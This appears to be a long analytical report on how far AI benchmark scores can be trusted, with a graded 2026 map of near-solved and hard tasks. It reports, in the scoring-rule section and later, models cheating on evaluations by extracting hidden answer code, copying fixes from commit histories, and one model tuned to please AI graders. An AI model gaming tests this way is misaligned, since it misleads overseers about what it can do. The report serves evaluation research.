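Expert review when a test is built does not catch enough of its errors. Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and Epoch AI once described the test's error rate as relatively low. Audits are starting to take less human work, because AI systems can do much of the searching. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though people had not yet checked those results.

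### Questions the model has seen

A test is contaminated when its problems or their answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its bug reports and fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number. These results show that some problems leaked, but not how much the leaks raised any model's score.

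*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates that effect by removing contaminated problems and recalculating the scores of the ten leading submissions. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on a related test, Multi-SWE-bench. On the SWE-bench Verified problems that take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on quicker problems. If that pattern is general, contamination inflates scores most on hard tasks, and whether a capability counts as near-solved depends on those tasks.

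Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion about its own model. *Section 6*, part of an outside summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model's gains on SWE-bench remained even after strict filtering of solutions that looked memorised. Another part of the summary, *SWE-bench*, explains that a Claude model rated each solution for signs of memorisation, such as copied code and distinctive comments. This is evidence that memory doesn't explain the whole rise. But Anthropic ran the check itself, and a search for copied text could easily miss a single remembered parameter name.

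The clearest evidence of leaked questions comes from base models, which have had only the first stage of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it also reproduced a typo ("examble"). The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model's output completely matched both the question and its reference answer.

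They then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

Marking every leaked question wrong is too harsh, because it assumes the model couldn't have answered any of them without the leak. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows how ERNIE did on the questions it did not reproduce from memory.

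| Benchmark | Share recited | Reported score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the other questions. It may have been able to solve most of the test anyway, or its training data may have included those questions too, even though it didn't reproduce them. Nobody can tell which from these results, so the scores can't support a grade in either direction.

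Changing the questions is more informative. In the same study, the coding agent Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 familiar programming tasks, but only 68.0% after small changes to their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the drop may occur because the changed tasks are harder for everyone. Testing people on both versions would show whether this is so. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes an earlier use of this method, a 2024 study in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on a new, unpublished version of GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

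Private test sets prevent recitation as long as they stay private, but the few that Akhtar and colleagues studied were about as saturated as public ones. *GIM* (2026) compares the public and private halves of one test across 47 model configurations. Ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public half. This suggests that recitation did not inflate scores on this test, although its public questions may have been too new for many of the models to have trained on them.

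Private questions also have a drawback, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes. One person with enough time could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, but outsiders had to rely on Epoch to find FrontierMath's errors. Some people may still have access to private questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems were unaware of these details.

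### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar game, discover its goal and plan its moves without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published two different results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day and explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries only those notes through the game. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the software condenses it, a step called compaction. The table shows the scores and costs for three of the six reasoning settings.

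| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Memory between moves made more difference here than the amount of reasoning.

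OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its argument is reasonable because its customers use these settings.

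ARC Prize now reports both the Standard figure, 62.7%, and the Provider Adapter figure, 99.9%. It treats the Standard figure as the "apples-to-apples" one because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. A map that ranks models should therefore use 62.7%. An entry about what any AI system can do can fairly use 99.9% too, as long as it names the Provider Adapter.

News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made this comparison too. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness. That is still a very large rise from 7.8%, but about 37 points of the reported jump came from the change of harness.

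The February upgrade of Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified harness also raised scores significantly on the same problems. A trend line that spans such an upgrade is evidence of progress only if somebody has rerun the older models with the new harness.

### The scoring rule

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different time horizons from the same runs because the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

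| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The middle estimate has a very wide interval because long tasks determine where the success curve falls, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative ones. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

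For a capability map, the first rule makes the most sense. A system that copies the expected answer hasn't shown that it can do the job, and copying won't work where no answer exists yet. The 11.3 hours may still be too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it hadn't found a shortcut. Cheating also affects tests that don't report it separately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

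Claude Opus 4.8's two scores on OSWorld 2.0 differed because one used full credit and the other partial credit. This choice can make a large difference even for a system that rarely fails a checkpoint. If a job has 27 checkpoints and a system passes each one 95% of the time, independently, its average partial score is 95%, but it finishes only about 25% of jobs (0.95²⁷). Full credit should decide whether a task is solved, but partial credit is better for spotting early progress because it rises as a system gets further through jobs it can't yet finish.

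ARC-AGI-3 uses a less obvious kind of partial credit, which compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, even though people can solve every game. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean it solved 62.7% of the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so it excludes people who gave up.

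### Who reports the result

Developers publish most scores for leading models themselves, and independent checks come weeks to months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). A developer can choose the harness, the number of attempts and which tests to mention, so even an honestly reported score tends to be favourable. Harness vendors also have an incentive to report favourable scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's own software, while the model's official score is 30.16%. The claim may well be true, given what the Provider Adapter did for Astra, but someone else needs to reproduce the result.

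Some leaderboards make test results easy to check. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which a team at Princeton maintains, marks the results the team has reproduced and shows the range of scores when there were several runs.

An outside evaluation may be only partly independent. METR ran its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

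An independent run also confirms only the score. Vals AI's 97.0% for Opus 5 is good evidence that the model passes SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the run used the same public problems and flawed tests as any other.

### A confidence label for each grade

Whoever assigns the grade can combine these checks into a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label should show confidence in the grade rather than in the score, because even a doubtful score can support a cautious grade.

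1. Write down the score with its date, test version, model, harness, scoring rule and the name of whoever ran the test.
2. Find an audit of the questions. Subtract the share that would reject correct work from 100%, and compare the score with that ceiling.
3. Look for results on private, new or altered questions.
4. Look for the same model's score under another harness. For any comparison between models or dates, use scores from one harness only.
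5. Find or calculate the score under the other reasonable scoring rules.
6. Find out whether anyone without a stake in the result has run the test.

At each step from the second on, the mapmaker asks whether the problem could plausibly change the grade. The answers determine the label:

- **high**: someone independent ran the test, and neither a known problem nor a missing check is likely to change the grade
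- **medium**: no known problem is likely to change the grade, but an important check is missing or weak
- **low**: a known problem could plausibly change the grade

Applied to the results above, with 90% as the bar for the first two claims, the labels would be:

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Astra with the Provider Adapter scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | High | ARC Prize ran the test on games outside the public set; all six reasoning settings gave at least 96.7% |
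| Opus 5 can fix 90% of bugs like those in SWE-bench Verified | Low | Removing leaked problems cut other systems' scores by up to 11.8%; the same cut would leave Opus 5 at about 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of software tasks that take a person four hours | Medium | The strictest rule gives at least 5 hours, but METR doubts all its estimates |
| GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of software tasks that take a person 40 hours | Low | The answer depends on how cheating counts |

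The two claims about Sol use the same data, but only the stronger one gets a low label. A mapmaker whose claim gets a low label can therefore try a weaker one before discarding the evidence.

The label also needs a date. In February, OpenAI had just recommended SWE-bench Pro and found little contamination in it, so a mapmaker could reasonably have labeled a grade based on that test "medium". By July, about 30% of the tasks appeared to be broken, and many of those grades would have needed a "low" label.

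## Tasks that are near-solved or approaching solution

By late 2026, AI systems had nearly solved many computer tasks with answers that people can check. They had made less progress on tasks that take hours or in which mistakes are easy to miss. Few tasks meet all three conditions of the working rule (reaching the 90% bar, matching human performance, and succeeding on the first attempt), sometimes only because nobody has measured the right thing.

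### Examinations, contests and puzzles

Written science exams are near-solved. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject scored about 65% on the larger set from which the questions were drawn. The model's score is above both this human baseline and the threshold for "near-solved". But the questions have been public since 2023, so the rating should not go any higher until someone has checked whether they leaked into the model's training data.

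Contest organisers write new problems every year, which removes most of that worry. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI says 11 of its solutions passed on the first submission and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The entry combined GPT-5 with an unreleased model, so no single named system meets the rule. That makes contest programming near-solved as of September 2025, and that grade is now more likely to be too low than too high.

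The ARC grid puzzles have a longer history. The table sets them beside FrontierMath Tier 4.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 21% (winner of the first contest, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | nearly 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | low single digits (launch, March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |

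ARC Prize verified the later score on both puzzle sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at only $0.52 per puzzle, so the result doesn't require an enormous budget. The score does depend on ARC Prize allowing two attempts at each grid. If the two guesses were independent, 98% with two would correspond to about 86% with one. The first-guess rate is probably higher, since a system that misreads a rule tends to misread it again, but ARC-AGI-1 stays at near-solved because that rate isn't available.

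ARC-AGI-2 was rated "approaching solution" in February. The best score, also achieved with two guesses per task, was about five points below the threshold and had risen by some 80 points in under a year. This rating is due for review because several stronger models have come out since.

Benchmark designers choose problems that the best current systems fail, which more or less guarantees a low score at launch. Once models improve at that kind of problem, they can start solving many of the items at about the same time. These steep rises therefore don't measure how fast AI acquires abilities in general. ARC Prize has already moved on to interactive games with ARC-AGI-3.

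### Set problems and open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath problems have answers that their writers already know. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, well above the 90% bar, and later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the problem set in June, so the early and late scores come from different versions, but errors in some of the problems can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

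No group of mathematicians has taken Tier 4 under the same conditions, so the score has no human baseline. The score also measures correct final answers, whereas a mathematician usually has to supply a proof. Very hard problems with a known, checkable answer are therefore near-solved.

Solving open problems is a different task. Epoch AI ran AI on 68 unsolved questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget, and got solutions to two. That is about 3%, though with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The human score on the same list was zero because nobody had solved any of the problems. AI therefore beat the human baseline but missed the bar by 87 percentage points. The bar may not make sense here, since some of the 68 problems could be out of reach of every known method.

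Claims of single breakthroughs have meanwhile become much grander. *AI #196*, a newsletter by thezvi, reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is strong evidence if the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, but a newsletter report is no substitute for confirmation by other mathematicians. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* also mentions an 87-year-old problem that AI helped to settle.

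Even if all these claims hold up, we can't calculate a success rate from them, because nobody has published how many famous problems the same systems tried and failed to solve. We do know how many problems were attempted in the Erdős run, but it was done only once, so open problems should stay ungraded until someone repeats it with the same budget and newer models. Given the autumn's news, a repeat would probably show a higher success rate.

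### Software and office work

An AI-driven port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust took 11 days. The size of the job is impressive, but ports suit AI unusually well. The old program already shows how the new one should behave, so there is little to decide about what to build, and tests written for the old version can check the result. The Bun port belongs on a map, with its date, as evidence that AI can do such a job, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often other ports would work.

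Better evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task needs | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. All of these rates are below the 90% bar. Because the two dated scores show a steep rise, "approaching solution" is the natural grade, although it rests on OpenAI's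 own estimates.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR measure that compares what people and AI agents spend to get the same improvement, so it doesn't need a pass mark. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people put about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, into each 1% gain in speed, and then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value than agents, was at most $3,300.

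Newer agents can improve work that skilled people have already heavily optimised. They are good value for small improvements, but paying a person was still cheaper for larger ones. METR says its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models have come out since the comparison.

Everyday office errands are harder for AI agents than their length suggests. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks in a simulation with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts, and runs each task three times. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra did best but passed all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. In another, they overlooked a child who needed picking up from school in 79.5% of cases.

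Because the three-run rule requires a system to pass three times in a row, Astra's score of under half doesn't mean that it failed most attempts. A system that succeeds 75% of the time, with each run independent, passes all three only 42% of the time. The stricter figure is the relevant one for an assistant that pays bills unsupervised. These errands are not near-solved, but we can't yet tell whether they are approaching solution, because ShellBench is too new to show a rate of improvement and OSWorld 2.0 has only one top score, 20.6%.

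### Breaking into a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from the first scan to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

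Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Against a 90% bar, the task counts as "approaching solution" because the number of steps completed and the number of full completions had both risen within months. That bar is too high for a defender, though, because an attacker may be able to retry.

On the other hand, AISI's range had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there is evidence that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network, but much weaker evidence that it can take over a bank's network. The grade should also be dated April, since developers have released several stronger models since then.

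### Persuasion and forecasting

AI has passed the human baseline in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Both groups are a much more demanding comparison than the "most humans" of the old five-class list.

The 90% bar doesn't fit persuasion because no canvasser persuades nine people in ten, and a refusal to donate isn't an error by the canvasser. A sensible criterion is whether the system outperforms professionals under the same conditions, and by that standard persuasion is near-solved. The evidence is still limited, because the study is a preprint and can't establish that the advantage would last through a months-long campaign in which people know they are dealing with a machine and can ask their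 friends.

Forecasting has a cleaner measure, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that occurs scores 0.04. On ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.081 in October 2025 after an adjustment for difficulty, and the best language model scored 0.101.

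The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap of 0.020 would take about 15 months to close. The institute projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Forecasting was therefore clearly "approaching solution" when the institute published this projection. The projected date has now arrived, so updating this grade with a new score is more urgent than updating any other on the map.

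### How to get a date from a rate

The forecasting example assumes that a score moves in a straight line. That works for a small gap, but not indefinitely, because a percentage can't exceed 100. A common alternative is to assume that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), multiply by the same factor in each period.

On OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. The odds of success therefore rose from 0.15 to 0.54, a factor of 3.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, a further factor of 7.4, which would take about 11 months at the same pace. The table compares the two methods, counting from October 2026.

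| Task length | Bar | Straight line | Constant growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 80% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 2 to 4 hours | 90% | 13 months | 16 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 80% | 14 months | 11 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 90% | 18 months | 15 months |

Every figure is under two years, so the choice of method doesn't change the grade, but a ceiling on the success rate could. If 15% of the tasks are impossible as written, because an instruction is ambiguous or a tool is broken, no agent can reach 90%. Anyone using this method should check for such tasks first, as they would for faulty questions in a benchmark.

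### When will AI manage eight-hour tasks?

The best-known rate for long software jobs comes from METR's time horizons, which the table below shows at 80% success. The GPT-5 figure and the one before it appear in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the Opus 4.5 figure appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Date | 80% horizon |
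|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | 3 h 06 min |

The last value was the best that METR had published by May 2026. To find when the horizon reaches eight hours, one multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings still to go:

months = doubling time × log₂(target / current)

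The current value is 186 minutes, so reaching eight hours (480 minutes) would take log₂(480 / 186), or 1.37, more doublings. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, reaching eight hours would take 9.6 months from May 2026, which gives a date of late February 2027. More recent estimates put the doubling time near four months, which shortens the wait to 5.5 months and moves the date to late October 2026. With the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) measured for the period since 2024, the date would be early September 2026.

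The forecast also depends heavily on which period in the table is extrapolated. In the seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by only a third, equivalent to doubling every 16 months. Someone who extrapolated that trend in November 2025 would have predicted that the horizon would reach eight hours in 2031. Over about the next five months, it grew almost sevenfold. METR's switch to a larger set of tasks in January may explain part of the jump, but the three similar values before it were clearly a poor basis for a forecast.

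METR has since published newer measurements, and its 20 November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that progress is still exponential on tasks with checkable results. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and presumably refer to a 50% success rate.

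Astra's 80% horizon can be roughly estimated from the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons in other models. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, which is at least five times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was almost eleven. If a week is 40 hours, ratios in that range would put Astra's 80% horizon between about 4 and 8 hours. On METR's kind of task, then, AI had either just reached the eight-hour mark by late 2026 or was perhaps one doubling short of it, so "approaching solution" is a safe grade.

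The median expert forecast for 80% success on eight-hour tasks is 2030. That looks far too cautious compared with the trend, unless the experts were thinking of ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for the tasks their own staff give to AI. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and tool errors, and about 9 minutes at Google. Putting those values into the same formula gives quite different dates.

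| Starting point | Doublings to 8 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks: 3 h 06 min, May 2026 | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| OpenAI's real tasks: 16 min, October 2026 | 4.9 | mid-2028 | August 2029 |
| Google's real tasks: 9 min, autumn 2026 | 5.7 | August 2028 | early 2030 |

So a forecast of 2030 is reasonable for real work inside a company but not for METR's tasks. Much of the apparent conflict between the trend and the experts' forecasts may arise because they are based on different tasks.

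The 16-minute figure also seems to conflict with OpenAI's success rates, which on the odds method would reach 80% for tasks of four to eight hours in less than a year. Both can follow from the same data if success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. In that case, agents do surprisingly well on long tasks but still fail a fifth of quite short ones, and the causes of failure on short tasks, such as missing context, may be slow to go away. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. The later dates therefore deserve more weight for anyone planning around real work.

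### Why the trend may not hold

METR's measurements of long tasks are uncertain. METR reports that its January 2026 suite had only 31 long tasks, of which five had measured human times and 26 had estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that this figure is very noisy, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

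ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that scales all the horizons equally doesn't change the slope. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's could be anywhere from about 1 hour 20 minutes to just over 7 hours, which would move the eight-hour date by around five months either way if horizons double every four months. He couldn't test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that would change the slope.

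The same proportional increase in task length is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty barely changes for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time averaged over many years includes some models that easily crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, so it may be too optimistic for later steps, such as the one from three hours to eight.

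Test tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores the results, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. His conclusion that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers goes too far, since success rates are also rising on OpenAI's real tasks. But those rates are much lower than on the test tasks.

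Part of the difference comes from how METR measures task length. It times skilled people who are new to the task, much like a new hire. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the code could be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as eight hours might take an insider less than one. Naam puts the gap between projected horizons and OpenAI's real ones at a factor of 33. Familiarity with the code could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three for messiness.

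Progress on checkable tasks may also fail to carry over to work that depends on judgement. In the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can score, but this is harder when success is ill-defined. Such training can even backfire. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted.

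Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of 50% success does not measure reliability. The 80% horizons partly answer this objection, as they are shorter but have grown at a similar rate. The objection still holds for 95% or 99% reliability, which METR has not measured because it would need many more very short tasks. Reliability also varies between tasks more than a single percentage suggests. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who can recognise which tasks such a system reliably completes can get far more out of it than the 50% figure implies.

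The trend could also accelerate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. AI may now be shortening the doubling time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index, the acceleration factor since October 2025 is 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

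If the whole field sped up that much, a doubling time of four months would shrink to about two. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look fast by comparison.

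These doubts are a reason to state an expected date as a range and to name the tasks it refers to, though none of them implies a particular correction.

### The grades

Confidence is in the grade, as before. "No grade" means that a single dated score can't separate "approaching solution" from "still exceptionally hard".

| Task | Best evidence | What is missing | Grade | Date of evidence | Confidence |
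|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written science examinations | GPQA Diamond, 94.3% | A check for leaked questions | Near-solved | February 2026 | Medium |
| Programming contests | ICPC finals, 12 of 12 | One system doing it alone | Near-solved | September 2025 | Medium |
| Simple grid puzzles | ARC-AGI-1, 98% | A first-guess score | Near-solved | February 2026 | High |
| Harder grid puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, 84.6% | About 5 points; a first-guess score | Approaching solution | February 2026 | Medium |
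| Hard mathematics with known answers | FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6% | A human baseline | Near-solved | September 2026 | Medium |
| Open mathematics problems | 2 of 68 Erdős problems | A second run | No grade | 2026 | – |
| Self-contained 8-hour software tasks, 80% bar | METR's 80% horizon, 3 h 06 min in May | A published 80% figure for newer models | Approaching solution | November 2026 | Medium |
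| Real research tasks of 2 to 8 hours | OpenAI, 46% and 35% | Over 40 points; an outside check | Approaching solution | October 2026 | Medium |
| Everyday office errands | ShellBench, under half passed three times | A second date | No grade | Late 2026 | – |
| Taking over an undefended network | AISI's 32-step range, 3 of 10 | Reliability; newer models | Approaching solution | April 2026 | Medium |
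| Persuading strangers | Better than debate champions and canvassers | Replication; longer campaigns | Near-solved | June 2026 | Medium |
| Forecasting world events | Brier score 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters | A current score | Approaching solution | October 2025 | Low |

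## Tasks that are still exceptionally hard

When AI scores badly on a task and newer systems do no better, progress may have stalled, but there are four other possible explanations: the test is no longer informative, the test is faulty, few people are working on the task, or progress is steady but too slow for the test to detect. Mistaking one of these for a stall usually makes a map of AI capabilities too pessimistic.

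### Telling a stall from its look-alikes

A worn-out test is the easiest to recognise because its scores are high. Claude Opus 5 fully completed about 31% of the long jobs in OSWorld 2.0, up from 20.6% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The older OSWorld test, with its two-minute desktop jobs, showed no improvement between the two models. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% in June, and *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives 83.4% for Opus 5. The older test had little room left, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a best score of 90.2% in August.

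A faulty test can keep scores near zero. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of long professional tasks in 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 12% of them and that every model scored zero in law. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model passes assignments on another legal test at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. If so, at least one model can do some demanding legal work. The zero on GDPx could be due to harder tasks, a stricter pass mark or a grading fault, and it would take an audit to find out which. SemiAnalysis also thinks that safety filters lowered some scores. Without the three fields where they interfered, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first.

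OSWorld 2.0 guarded against this problem by having two people complete every job from start to finish before release and removing any that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

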